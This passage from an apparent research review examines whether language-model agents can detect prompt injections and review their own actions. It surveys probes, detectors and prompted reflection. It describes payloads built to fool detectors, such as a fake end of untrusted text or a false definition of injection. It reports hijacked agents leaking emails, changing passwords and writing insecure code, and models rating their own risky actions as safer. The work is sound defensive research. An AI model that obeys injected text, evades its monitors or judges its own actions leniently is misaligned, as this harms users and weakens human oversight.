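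More careful detectors do much better. One of them, AgentWatcher (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), checks an agent's proposed action in two steps. First, software measures how much attention the words of the action give to each part of the retrieved text, selects the three places that get the most, and keeps about 200 tokens around each. Second, a small model in a new call receives these excerpts, the user's task, the action and a list of written rules about what counts as an injection. It briefly explains its reasoning, gives a verdict and copies out any payload it has found.

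On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in the tool results of office and banking agents, AgentWatcher cut attack success from 22% to 1% or less, while the agent's success at ordinary tasks fell only from 73% to 71%. On a benchmark of web agents, attack success fell from 31% to 2%. DataSentinel did much worse in the same tests, despite near-perfect results elsewhere. It left attack success on AgentDojo at 13 to 14%, and it lowered the model's score at finding passages in long documents from 100% to 8% even when there was no attack.

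Wang and colleagues also tested nearly the same model as both agent and detector. With Qwen3 4B as the agent, one type of injection succeeded in 10% of cases and another in 19%. Adding a detector built on Qwen3 4B reduced both rates to zero. The detector had extra training, but a version without it did almost as well in the main AgentDojo test, keeping attack success at 2% or less. These results support the argument behind PromptArmor that a model can recognise injections it would otherwise have followed. However, the detector ran in a new conversation, and these injections contained nothing aimed at it.

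Wang and colleagues then added text aimed at the detector, on a set of code-completion tasks. The last column below is the success rate with the detector divided by the rate without it. This is a rough conditional miss rate if the payloads that got past the detector would also have worked without it.

| Text aimed at the detector | Success without detector | Success with detector | Share still getting through |
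|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 3% | 9% |
| Claim that the environment is safe | 28% | 3% | 11% |
| Warning against false alarms | 21% | 4% | 19% |
| Fake end of the untrusted text | 22% | 7% | 32% |
| False definition of prompt injection | 22% | 9% | 41% |

The added text made the payloads less effective against the agent, but the best version was about four times as likely to get past the detector. Overall, it raised the attacker's success rate from 3% to 9%, a much smaller gain than the collapse of known-answer detection would suggest. This supports the claim that a payload is harder to write when it must work on both the agent and the reviewer. Wang and colleagues also used two automated searches that rewrote payloads in response to both the agent and the detector. These succeeded in 55% and 60% of attempts without the detector, and in 6% and 8% with it. A more determined attacker might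 do better, and Wang and colleagues say that robustness against strong adaptive attacks remains very difficult.

The false definition was the most successful addition, perhaps because it changes the standard for the verdict instead of demanding a particular verdict. Ding and colleagues (2026) changed the standard directly by making small edits to the wording of a judge's real criteria. The edits cut the judge's accuracy on questions of harmlessness by up to 27.9%, while its results on standard benchmarks stayed normal. A payload can only imitate the judge's criteria, so it should have less effect than a real edit.

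Even a detector that resists manipulation must distinguish attacks from harmless instructions. In one test, an agent's task was to buy a pencil set, and its inbox contained an email from Alice that asked for a replacement light bulb and gave her account password. AgentWatcher flagged the email as an injection, but the benchmark's designers had meant it to be harmless. Wang and colleagues concede that some harmless instructions look just like attacks unless the detector has information about how far to trust the sender. The check also takes about eight seconds, so they suggest running it only before risky actions.

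Rennervate, described in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025), detects injections from a model's attention patterns instead of asking a model for a written verdict. It is trained to recognise the patterns that appear when a model treats retrieved text as instructions. It flags individual tokens, so software can delete the payload and let the agent continue. The paper reports that Rennervate outperformed 15 other defences across five models and six datasets, and held up against attackers who knew how it worked. A payload can't make Rennervate approve it just by telling it to, though it might still change the attention patterns. The method needs access to the model's internal workings, so developers who use a commercial model through an API usually can't use it.

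Developers can also have several judges vote. In Maloyan's tests, the adaptive search that fooled Gemma 3 4B in 73.8% of trials fooled a committee of three different models in 39.4%, five models in 26.8% and seven in 19.3%. Voting alone can't explain this drop, because if each of seven judges failed independently 73.8% of the time, a majority would fail in about 92% of trials. Even if each were as robust as GPT-4 was against the adaptive search, a majority would fail in about 41%. The payloads must therefore have worked much less often on most of the other models. Maloyan also attributes the gain to differences between the models, and found in preliminary tests that committees from a single model family gained much less. An attacker who could test payloads on the whole committee might do considerably better than 19.3%.

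### What trained defences learn

Training a model to resist or detect injections can teach it what attacks usually look like instead of what makes them attacks. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested this by putting two unrelated, harmless exam questions into one prompt and counting how often the model refused each. An ordinary Llama 3 refused the first question 0.5% of the time and the second 4%. After training with StruQ, a method that teaches a model to ignore instructions inside data, it refused the first 6% of the time and the second 90%. The training examples often had attacks late in the prompt, and the model had apparently learned to refuse whatever came late. When a model is asked to review untrusted text already in its context, the request also comes after that text, so a model trained this way might refuse to answer it.

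Certain words had a similar effect on separate detectors. Lakera's detector flagged 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts but 58.5% of harmless prompts that contained words common in attacks. The words may not explain the whole gap, because the two sets contained different prompts. When Li, Yu and colleagues removed the words from the second set, Lakera's rate fell only to 47.7%, while the rate for ProtectAI's detector fell from 53.9% to 23.8%. The words therefore caused less than a fifth of Lakera's false alarms on those prompts, but over half of ProtectAI's.

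These are all false alarms, not missed attacks. But a detector that relies on familiar words is also likely to miss attacks that avoid them. Zhong and colleagues blame both kinds of error in existing classifiers on this reliance. It may also help explain why the detectors Biswas tested did much worse on some types of attack than on others. A detector can therefore score well on a fixed test set because the attacks resemble those in its training data, then do badly when an attacker rewrites them.

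The judges and detectors in these experiments had not worked on the agent's task or obeyed the payload before they were asked for a verdict, so an already compromised conversation can't explain their failures. Injected text can therefore steer a model even when the model is only asked to review it. However, AgentWatcher shows that a model can catch most standard payloads and many adapted ones when it gets a new conversation, the user's task and specific rules. An in-context reviewer also reads the agent's own reasoning and actions, and none of these experiments measures how much that changes its verdict. It could do worse than a fresh judge because the agent's reasoning favours the attack, or better because it knows more about what the user wanted.

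## Can a model notice the injection when asked in the same conversation?

Asking an in-context reviewer for a verdict is worthwhile only if the model has information that it wasn't using while it worked on the user's task. Quite a lot of evidence suggests that it does. After reading a payload, an agent may have some information about the injection but never mention it, or it may describe the injection correctly and follow it anyway. A review question addresses the first failure directly, but it prevents the second only if the answer changes what the agent does next.

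### What the activations contain

A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes as it reads text. To find out whether they carry a particular fact, researchers train a *linear probe*, which computes a score *z* = *w* · *h* + *b*, where *h* is the list of activations at one position, *w* is a list of learned weights, and *b* is a learned constant. If high scores reliably go with injections, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form, whether or not the model uses it. *Get my drift?* (2024) applied this method to injected tasks. Its probe did well even when the user's question and the injected question were about the same paragraph, so a sudden change of subject can't explain the result.

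In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended this to agents. They took activations from eight open models, with between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, just before each model wrote its first token in response to a tool result. They trained a probe to detect whether that result contained a payload, using eight combinations of environment, attack and system prompt, then tested it on 16 combinations in which all three were new. At each model's best layer, the probe's AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen injected turn scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

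The trace also remains when the attack works. Dong and colleagues had a language model rewrite payloads repeatedly and kept the versions that hijacked the agent. The same probes, without retraining, scored 0.999 on Qwen3 8B and 0.992 on Gemma 4 31B. These payloads were evolved to control the agent, not to evade a probe, but they show that a probe can still clearly detect an injection in an agent's activations when the agent obeys it. The trace is present even before a model is trained as an assistant. Probes on the base versions of two Qwen models, trained only to predict text, scored 0.964 and 0.945.

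A very high score doesn't prove that a probe has found the injection itself. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), which used only 80 runs, compares each injected step with the clean step at the same point in the same run, because a probe may otherwise learn the length or position of the text. Dong and colleagues found that the gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks narrowed as they added training data, and a probe trained on AgentDojo scored 0.965 on two other benchmarks. So shortcuts may inflate the scores a little but probably don't account for most of the signal.

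Different methods read different things, which is a bigger problem for the in-context reviewer. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) adapted five of these methods to the same 2,000 attacks on each of two models and scored successful and failed attacks separately. Each figure in the table is an AUROC against the same 1,000 harmless prompts.

| What the method reads | Qwen, attack worked | Qwen, attack failed | Gemma, attack worked | Gemma, attack failed |
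|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of an injection (PIShield) | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Concepts the model is ready to express (J-lens) | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Exposure to an injection (Dong and colleagues) | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Resemblance to a system message | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention leaving the user's task (Attention Tracker) | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

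The J-lens row matters most here because the method translates activations into words the model could go on to say. On Gemma, it separated failed attacks from harmless prompts fairly well but did little better than guessing on successful ones. If a reviewer's stated verdict draws on the same concepts, the reviewer would miss more injections in the runs where the agent had obeyed, and its conditional miss rate would be well above its ordinary one. On Qwen, the drop was much smaller. Attention shows the opposite pattern, but software can measure it from outside, while the model may be unable to put it into words. The successful attacks could also have been subtler. Gupta and Tembey had replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions, so the two groups differed in more than their outcome.

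### What the model reports

Dong and colleagues also inserted a two-option question at the start of a model's private reasoning, just after a tool result, and measured the probability the model gave to each option. They asked every question twice with the options swapped, to cancel out any preference for the first. In seven of the eight models, answers about the best of 96 statements about injections separated injected turns from clean ones with an AUROC between 0.837 and 0.947, without a probe. Qwen3 8B scored highest, on whether a tool output contained a directive about how it should respond.

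On the hardest attacks in the same study, Qwen3 8B did what the attacker wanted 47% of the time. So a model that is easy to hijack can usually detect, inside the same conversation, that a tool result contains instructions directed at it. This pair of numbers is the best support I know of for partial independence.

This result calls for caution because Dong and colleagues picked the best statement after seeing the results, and their score mixes turns in which the agent resisted with turns in which it obeyed, so it doesn't give a conditional miss rate. The wording of the statement also mattered. The general statement that there was a risk of prompt injection wasn't the best match for the probe in any model, while concrete statements about directives or malicious instructions often were. As with the judges, a narrow question seems to work better than a broad one.

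Models often mention the danger without being asked. Dong and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read the reasoning and action in 634 turns where Qwen3 8B had just encountered an injection and the probe had flagged it. In 31% of the turns, Qwen's reasoning never considered any risk or conflict with the user's task. In 47%, Qwen recognised the risk but didn't defend against it successfully in that turn. In the remaining 22%, it recognised the risk and acted safely. A review question could help with the 31%. In the 47%, Qwen had already produced something like the reviewer's answer, but that wasn't enough for a successful defence.

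*The Window Is in the Reasoning* reports the same separation between noticing an injection and deciding whether to obey it. In banking tasks where only some runs were hijacked, the agent discussed the payload early in its reasoning in most of the runs where it obeyed and in nearly half of the runs where it resisted. Some hijacks leave no trace in the written reasoning, so a reviewer relying on that reasoning would find no sign of them. In one run, the agent reasoned about last month's bill, concluded that the user's message was unclear, and then followed the payload's instruction to change the account password. It did the same in all four reruns from that point.

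Resisting an injection doesn't show that the model noticed it, either. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent that rejects an instruction as illegitimate from one that carries on because the instruction doesn't fit its task. A low attack success rate can therefore coexist with poor detection, and the second kind of agent loses its protection when an attacker writes an injection that fits the task.

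*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap. When the researchers altered models' earlier output, the models often went back to their usual answers without reporting that the inserted text wasn't theirs.

Self-checks can fail completely when the interference isn't in the text. Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, edited models' activations to make them write a haiku about a different subject from the one in the prompt. Written warnings restored the true subject in only 3 to 4% of answers, and a self-check restored it in none of 24 trials. But the edit left nothing in the prompt to find, whereas a payload is text that the model can reread and quote. Ou also delivered the self-check through the activations instead of as a written question, so the result is weak evidence about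 asking a model to check a web page.

### Prompting the agent to reflect

Dong and colleagues compared several ways to get an agent to act on what it has noticed, none of which involves retraining. One adds a warning to the system prompt, another adds a reminder after every tool result, and a third, SAFEPATH, starts the agent's reasoning with a general commitment to safety. Their own method starts the reasoning with a more specific first-person passage, stating that the model may have just seen an injected task, must not carry it out, and should identify what the user originally wanted. They applied this passage either at every turn or only when the probe detected an injection, in which case they kept applying it for the next three turns.

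The table gives attack success on the hardest attacks, followed by the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

| Method | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 27B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 47% / 66% | 43% / 94% | 35% / 92% | 44% / 71% |
| Warning in system prompt | 39% / 72% | 31% / 93% | 3% / 92% | 26% / 66% |
| Reminder after each tool result | 18% / 68% | 8% / 91% | 0.1% / 89% | 15% / 66% |
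| General safety reasoning | 43% / 60% | 20% / 79% | 4% / 84% | 33% / 56% |
| Specific reasoning, every turn | 4% / 54% | 3% / 83% | 0% / 82% | 7% / 56% |
| Specific reasoning, when probe fires | 3% / 69% | 3% / 88% | 0% / 90% | 7% / 67% |

The reminder worked better than the system-prompt warning on all four models, which suggests that an instruction can work well even when it comes after the payload. The specific passage worked better still, but general safety reasoning in the same position was much weaker, so the content of the reflection matters at least as much as its position. These effects are large for a few sentences of text, and they are the clearest sign that a model can use information about an injection once prompted to do so.

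A security-reviewer instruction is slightly different because it asks the model to find out whether there is a problem, while the specific passage tells it that there may be one and what to do about it. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* includes a prompt-only test that is closer to a review. The researchers told an untrained Qwen3 8B to restate the user's goal, identify any injection attempts, and think about the best action. Attack success across AgentDojo fell only from 17.0% to 14.8%. It dropped from 32% to 9% on travel tasks but rose from 31% to 37% on banking tasks. The two studies used different attacks and settings, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the same model can gain a great deal from one kind of reflection and very little from another.

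More reasoning isn't reliably safer. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, turning reasoning on lowered attack success from 42% to 32% on Qwen3 8B, but raised it from 6% to 51% on a small Nemotron model and from 62% to 80% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A plausible explanation is that the main payload was disguised as a message from the user, so the agent had to choose between two requests that both looked legitimate, and reasoning led some models to choose the wrong one.

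Dong and colleagues found that even the specific passage sometimes failed after it had been applied, in 108 of 4,260 runs. In one, the user wanted a French restaurant in Paris that was open on Sunday. The agent's reasoning restated the request, picked a suitable restaurant and said it would give the user the details. Its next action was to email its notes to an outside address. A reviewer reading that reasoning would have approved it, so the software has to check the action too.

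Some newer models seem to need less help. With no defence beyond the benchmark's system prompts, GLM-5.2 carried out the attacker's task in 0.4% of runs where an injection appeared, and Kimi K3 in 1.5%. In these two models and Gemma 4 31B, the statements that best matched the probe were about whether an injection was influencing the model's planned response, while in the more vulnerable models they were mostly about what the tool output contained. Dong and colleagues suggest that safer models connect the signal to their next action, though eight models are too few to establish this.

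### Training the agent to reflect

*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* tries to build that connection through training. The researchers used 402 user tasks in five tool environments, including hotel booking and a Windows command line. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 38 malicious tasks to inject, and the researchers added 285 ordinary requests from unrelated runs so that injected text wouldn't always look hostile. This produced 3,698 runs with 22,339 agent steps, and about 38% of the tool results contained an injection. At each step, the researchers sampled three actions from the agent as it was before training. The expert's reasoning, about 400 tokens per step, explained what was wrong with any action that followed the injected instructions.

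On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, training cut attack success from 17.0% to 1.1% on Qwen3 8B and from 7.6% to 1.3% on Llama 3.1 8B. The trained Qwen model also received the reflection instruction, but that instruction did so little for the untrained model that training must account for nearly all of the improvement. On tasks without attacks, Llama's completion rate rose from 28% to 37%, perhaps because the training also included examples of an expert using tools, while Qwen's fell from 61% to 52%.

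The researchers then trained a separate attacking model against each version of the agent using RL-Hammer, which rewards the attacker for payloads that work. On Qwen3 8B, the final attacker succeeded in 59.5% of cases when the agent had not received the training and 17.0% when it had. On Llama, the rates were 98.5% and 17.5%. With Meta SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer responses that ignore injected instructions, the attack success rate on Llama was 69.5%.

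In a variation directly relevant to the reviewer role, the researchers trained another copy of Qwen3 8B to restate the user's goal and identify the injection, but not to compare safe and unsafe actions. The adaptive attacker succeeded against it 65% of the time, about as often as against the untrained model. Learning to point out an injection was therefore not enough, and the agent also had to learn why the action it was inclined to take would be wrong.

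The benefit also depended on the agent writing out its reasoning. When the researchers switched reasoning off in the trained Qwen3 8B, attack success on AgentDojo went back up to 14.3%. This supports the idea that reflection in the same context can help a model resist injections, but this model was trained to reflect at every step. A developer who adds a review question to an ordinary model can't expect the same result.

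### When the attacker knows about the check

The figures for prompted reflection come from fixed payloads, and Dong and colleagues say they never optimised an attack against their defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) shows how much such optimisation can matter. It tested a prompting method that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to remind the model of it. Fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search for better payloads succeeded more than 95% of the time. People in a red-teaming competition also found 178 payloads that worked.

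A common trick was to present the attacker's task as something the agent had to do before it could finish the user's task. Restating the user's goal doesn't expose this, because the injected text describes the attacker's task as necessary for that goal. An in-context reviewer that asks whether an action helps with the user's request would face the same problem, and it would read the false explanation in the same context as the real request.

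Training doesn't remove the problem. The search attack in *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded against Meta SecAlign 96% of the time, compared with 2% for fixed attacks. Agents trained to reflect resisted RL-Hammer much better than Meta SecAlign did, with 17% of attacks getting through. But that test used only 100 cases and one kind of attacker, so attacks may succeed more often in the future.

### False alarms and timing

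A question that names the danger can make a model suspicious of harmless text. In the table above, applying the specific passage at every turn lowered ordinary task completion by 10 to 15 percentage points on the four models. Applying it only when the probe fired recovered most of that loss and left attack success about the same. Most of the loss therefore came from turns with no injection to find. A review prompt that runs after every tool result isn't limited to suspicious turns, and a developer who uses a commercial model usually can't add that limit because the probe needs access to activations. The milder reminder lowered completion by at most about five points on these models, so the loss depends on how strongly the prompt is worded.

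Ordinary benchmarks may also understate how much the defense hinders legitimate tasks. *RAISED* (2026) points out that tool results can contain instructions the agent should follow, such as a website's request to enter a code sent to the user's inbox. An agent that treats every such instruction as an attack can't finish the job. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a similar problem with a warning, placed after the retrieved text, not to reveal private information, because users sometimes want the agent to share that information with someone they trust.

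The model may also be asked too late. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Qwen3 8B without reasoning acted in the same step as it first read the payload in 29% of hijacked banking runs and 66% of hijacked workplace messaging runs. A review in the next turn would come after the action in those cases unless the software held the action until the review finished.

With reasoning on, there is a little more time to intervene. The researchers stopped the agent's reasoning at different points and had the agent continue several times from each. On banking tasks where the outcome varied, the first 30% of the reasoning accounted for 36% of that variation, and the first 70% accounted for 62%. They suggest restating the user's task while the agent is still reasoning, but they didn't test this.

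Waiting until the agent has drafted its action has another drawback. Dong and colleagues found that the trace of an injection was strongest just before the agent began its response and weaker once it had written a tool call. Probes for an injection anywhere earlier in the conversation (0.874 to 0.932) also did worse than probes for one in the latest tool result (0.959 to 0.976). A developer who wants to ask the agent about an injection should therefore ask right after the tool result arrives, and still hold any risky action for a separate check.

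## Does a model go easy on its own actions?

When an agent drafts a risky action, an in-context reviewer has to judge what the same model just wrote. In most research on whether models are lenient towards their own work, a model compares its own answer with another model's. Fewer studies test how models judge a single action of their own, but that task is much closer to security review.

### Preferring its own answers

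*Self-preference bias* is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good outputs from others. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured it by comparing models' choices with people's. In each test pair, the judge had written one of the two answers, and a person had already picked the better one. The bias is then

P(judge agrees | the person preferred the judge's answer) − P(judge agrees | the person preferred the other answer).

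GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the pairs where they preferred its own answer, but in only 42.5% of the others, which gives a bias of 0.52. A judge without the bias would agree equally often in both cases and score zero. Vicuna 13B and Koala 13B also clearly favoured their own answers. Three of the eight models scored below zero, so they undervalued theirs.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that models recognise their own writing. They had three models write and judge summaries of news articles. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time when shown it alongside one from another source, without being told which was which. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time. Versions that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. On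 one of the two collections of articles, swapping the author labels reversed the preferences of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so that each favoured the summary labelled with its name. On the other, the labels made no clear difference.

Wataoka and colleagues offered a simpler explanation that doesn't require recognition. A model may favour its own writing because that writing usually has low *perplexity*, meaning its words are unsurprising to the model. Four of the six open models they examined favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did. At similar perplexity, these models favoured their own answers about as often as other models' answers. But the researchers couldn't calculate perplexity for GPT-4, which had the largest bias.

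Perplexity also depends on what comes before the text. In a compromised conversation, the payload makes the upload command easier to predict than it would be in a new conversation that contained only the user's request. If familiarity makes models lenient, a hijacked agent's own context is a bad place to judge the command, though neither study tested this.

A model can also be right to prefer its own answers. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs behind its score, so a judge that nearly always picked GPT-4 would usually have agreed with them. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, where software can check each answer, to separate merit from favouritism. Each of 11 judges compared its own answers with those of the same seven other models. Judges that solved more problems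 were better at spotting the right answer. When the strongest judges preferred their own answer to a mathematics problem and only one of the two answers was right, theirs was the right one more than 95% of the time.

The bias shows up when the judge's own answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues define the *harmful self-preference propensity* as the probability that a judge prefers its own answer when that answer is wrong and the other is right, which has the same form as a conditional miss rate. For Qwen2.5 72B, it was 86% in mathematics and 73% on factual questions. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but they tended to prefer their own answer more often when it was wrong. Writing out reasoning before the verdict lowered these rates considerably.

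However, a model that can't solve a problem may pick a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem. They counted only the extra preference for the judge's own answer as self-preference. When they repeated four earlier studies this way, using 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured bias. About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

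The table gives some of their results. The last column is the judge's chance of picking its own worse answer minus its chance of picking another model's worse answer.

| Judge and task | Chance of picking its own worse answer | Extra preference for its own |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54% | 20 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, factual questions | 62% | 19 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 21% | −4 points |
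| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65% | 23 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47% | −23 points |

The last row is from a repeat of part of the experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, and it shows the opposite effect, with GPT-4 less likely to pick its own inferior summary than another model's. The samples are small, from 20 cases in the first row to 104 in the last. Some larger models still show a substantial bias. Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning helped less consistently than Chen and colleagues had reported, and it made some Qwen judges more biased.

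Open-ended answers need a different control, because software can't check them. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected human ratings of 5,364 answers from nine models and had the same nine models rate them. They then fitted an equation that, in simplified form, is

judge's score = *a* + *b* × human score + *γ* (if the answer is the judge's own) + *λ* (if it comes from the same family of models).

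The constants *a* and *b* account for judges that are generally more generous or less sensitive to quality than people, so *γ* measures only the bonus a judge gives itself. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave themselves a bonus of around 0.02, on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.9 and 1. Llama 3 8B marked itself down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their own family. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Pombal and colleagues have since found the same family preference in judges that score answers against a rubric.

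Self-preference therefore seems real but much smaller than the early figures suggested. It is also a poor guide to security review, because a reviewer rarely has an alternative action to compare with the agent's. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which used independent models to control for quality, lists agent tasks among the tasks that still need study.

### Missing its own errors

A model can also overlook an error that it knows how to correct. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in a model's own reply or in a user's message and let the model continue. In the simplest case, the question was 1 + 1 and the planted text gave the answer as 3. Llama corrected the user but let the same sentence stand in its own reply. Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

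1 − P(correct final answer | error in the model's turn) ÷ P(correct final answer | error in the user's turn).

A score of 0% means the position of the error makes no difference, and 100% means the model never recovers from an error in its own turn. Fourteen open models without reasoning averaged 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.4%.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five widely used collections of training examples, the median example contained none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning models had small or negative blind spots. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of those two collections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

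Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. This is encouraging for in-context review, because a review question also interrupts the model and gets it to look again. But Tsui's models weren't under attack, and their context contained no arguments for the error.

Tsui planted the errors, so the result shows the effect of where an error appears, not who made it. In two small models, the activations differed in a consistent pattern between the two positions. When Tsui shifted the activations towards the pattern for a user's message, the models corrected more of the errors in their own turns. "Wait" hardly changed this pattern, so it probably works in another way.

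Presenting a model's mistake as a user's helps only if the model knows enough to find the error. When Tsui did this with real mistakes that models had made, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. In many of the remaining cases, the model may not have known the answer. A hijacked agent might benefit more from this change, since agents often have information about an injection even while they obey it.

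### The same action in a different place

Khullar and colleagues tested something closer to security review. They asked models to rate actions, including code that the models had written after following an injection. Models rated an action more favourably when it appeared as their own, which the researchers call *self-attribution bias*. The action itself was the same, so its quality and style can't explain the difference.

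The experiment used three formats. In the same-turn format, the model writes code and rates it in a single reply. In the previous-turn format, the code appears in the model's earlier reply and the user then asks for a rating. In the baseline, the user presents the code for rating in a new conversation. The ten models tested came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and included Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

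One test used SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems from GitHub. Khullar and colleagues selected problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, had the models write patches, and ran SWE-bench's tests to see which patches worked. Without seeing the test results, the models rated how likely their patches were to be correct. When they did this in a new conversation, a working patch had a 99% chance of scoring higher than a failing one (an AUROC of 0.99). The chance fell to 89% when they rated a patch in the same turn they wrote it, and to 92% when they rated it in the next turn.

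A developer can't fix this just by raising the pass mark, because the models inflated their ratings of failing patches more than those of working ones, so the two groups' scores overlapped more. If a model instead added two points to its rating of every patch it wrote, raising the pass mark by two would restore the old decisions, and the AUROC wouldn't change.

The exact figures warrant some caution because 0.99 is surprisingly high for a judge that only reads the code. One reader, commenting on an online summary by Khullar and colleagues, noticed that almost every judge scored GPT-5's patches lower than patches from the much smaller GPT-5 nano. The reader wondered whether the models were poor judges of code, though this wouldn't explain why ratings changed with the format.

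In another test, the researchers planted injections in a project's files. These were comments, written as if by one of the project's maintainers, that encouraged insecure code. They led to faults such as database queries open to SQL injection or dependencies without fixed versions. The researchers kept a patch only if the model had followed the comment and written the vulnerability into its code. They then asked how risky the patch was and whether to approve it.

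Every patch in this test came from a hijacked run, so the approval rate is the share of hijacked patches that the reviewer misses. In one setting, self-attribution made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed an injection. The increase was especially large in the previous-turn format, which is how most developers would add an in-context reviewer. But a fivefold rise could take the miss rate from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%, which would call for very different decisions about whether to use the reviewer.

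In a simulation where agents could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Such reversals were rare, but five to ten times as common as reversals in the other direction.

In new conversations, a model's average ratings of insecure patches usually stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the prompt attributed the patches to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. This seems to conflict with the effect of swapping labels in the experiment by Panickssery and colleagues. A label may be enough to decide between two similar summaries but have little effect on the rating of a patch with a visible security flaw. Khullar and colleagues varied the attribution in new conversations, so the result doesn't show whether a label could reduce the bias when the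 code is still in the model's own turn.

Changing how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated risky code had no consistent effect on the bias. This differs from what Chen and colleagues found, perhaps because their judges could use the extra reasoning to solve a math problem again and check the original answer against the new one. A model rating the risk of its own action has no independent result to check its rating against.

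### Authorship or exposure to the payload

The fivefold increase could have two causes. In the agent's own conversation, the model had written the patch and had also read the planted comment, which might have persuaded it that the maintainers wanted the insecure code. If the judge in the new conversation saw only the patch, moving the patch there removed both influences. If that judge also saw the comment, the increase must come from how the conversation presented the patch.

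The appendix to the paper by Khullar and colleagues doesn't resolve this. It includes prompts only for the correctness test, in which the fresh judge receives the patch and a description of the problem. For the risk test, it describes the patch as an unlabeled proposal but doesn't state whether the judge also saw the modified files. The result therefore shows that review in the compromised conversation can be much worse than review in a new one, but not how much of the difference comes from authorship.

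Khullar and colleagues also had models rate one another's patches. In both coding tests, moving a patch from a new conversation into the judge's previous turn changed the rating most when the judge had written the patch. The risky-code result is weaker evidence that authorship matters, because the researchers kept only patches whose author had followed the planted comment. A model judging its own patch had therefore already followed that comment, while a different model might have resisted it. If the comment was visible in the previous-turn format, it could have influenced the patch's author more than the other judges. The correctness test had no planted comments, so it avoids this problem.

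In an earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), models rated the risk of actions such as clicking a phishing link, first as a proposal and then after the researchers had made them take the action. Across 65 high-risk scenarios, the average rating fell from 82 to 61 out of 100 when the researchers asked for it in the turn after the action, and by 15.6 points when they asked in the same turn. The models had the same information both times, so exposure to the phishing material can't explain the drop.

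The models had not chosen these actions themselves, so the actions' position in the conversation was enough to change the ratings. This fits Tsui's finding that models overlook planted errors in their own turns. Tsui didn't ask the models to check anything, but these models had to give a risk rating and were still more lenient, so a direct question doesn't remove the effect.

Repetition is another possible cause. A reader of the summary by Khullar and colleagues asked how much of the effect came from having the same content in the context twice, and how much from the process that led the model to write that content. The difference matters to developers because a review prompt that quotes the proposed action also repeats it. Repetition is less likely to explain the same-turn results, where the model rates the code immediately after writing it.

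### Why tests on other models' actions miss the bias

A judge works *on-policy* when it rates its own output and *off-policy* when it rates output from elsewhere. Off-policy tests are convenient because developers can label a set of actions once and reuse it for every new monitor. But these tests can miss most of a model's bias toward its own actions, even when each action appears in the assistant's turn.

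The correctness test shows how much off-policy results can overstate a model's ability to judge its own patches. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the two formats that presented them as Sonnet's own, its AUROC was 0.99 in both. When it rated patches it had actually written, the on-policy case, its AUROC was 0.89 and 0.92. A developer who saw only the off-policy results would conclude that a follow-up question worked about as well as a new conversation, and might then set an approval threshold that lets through far more bad patches than expected.

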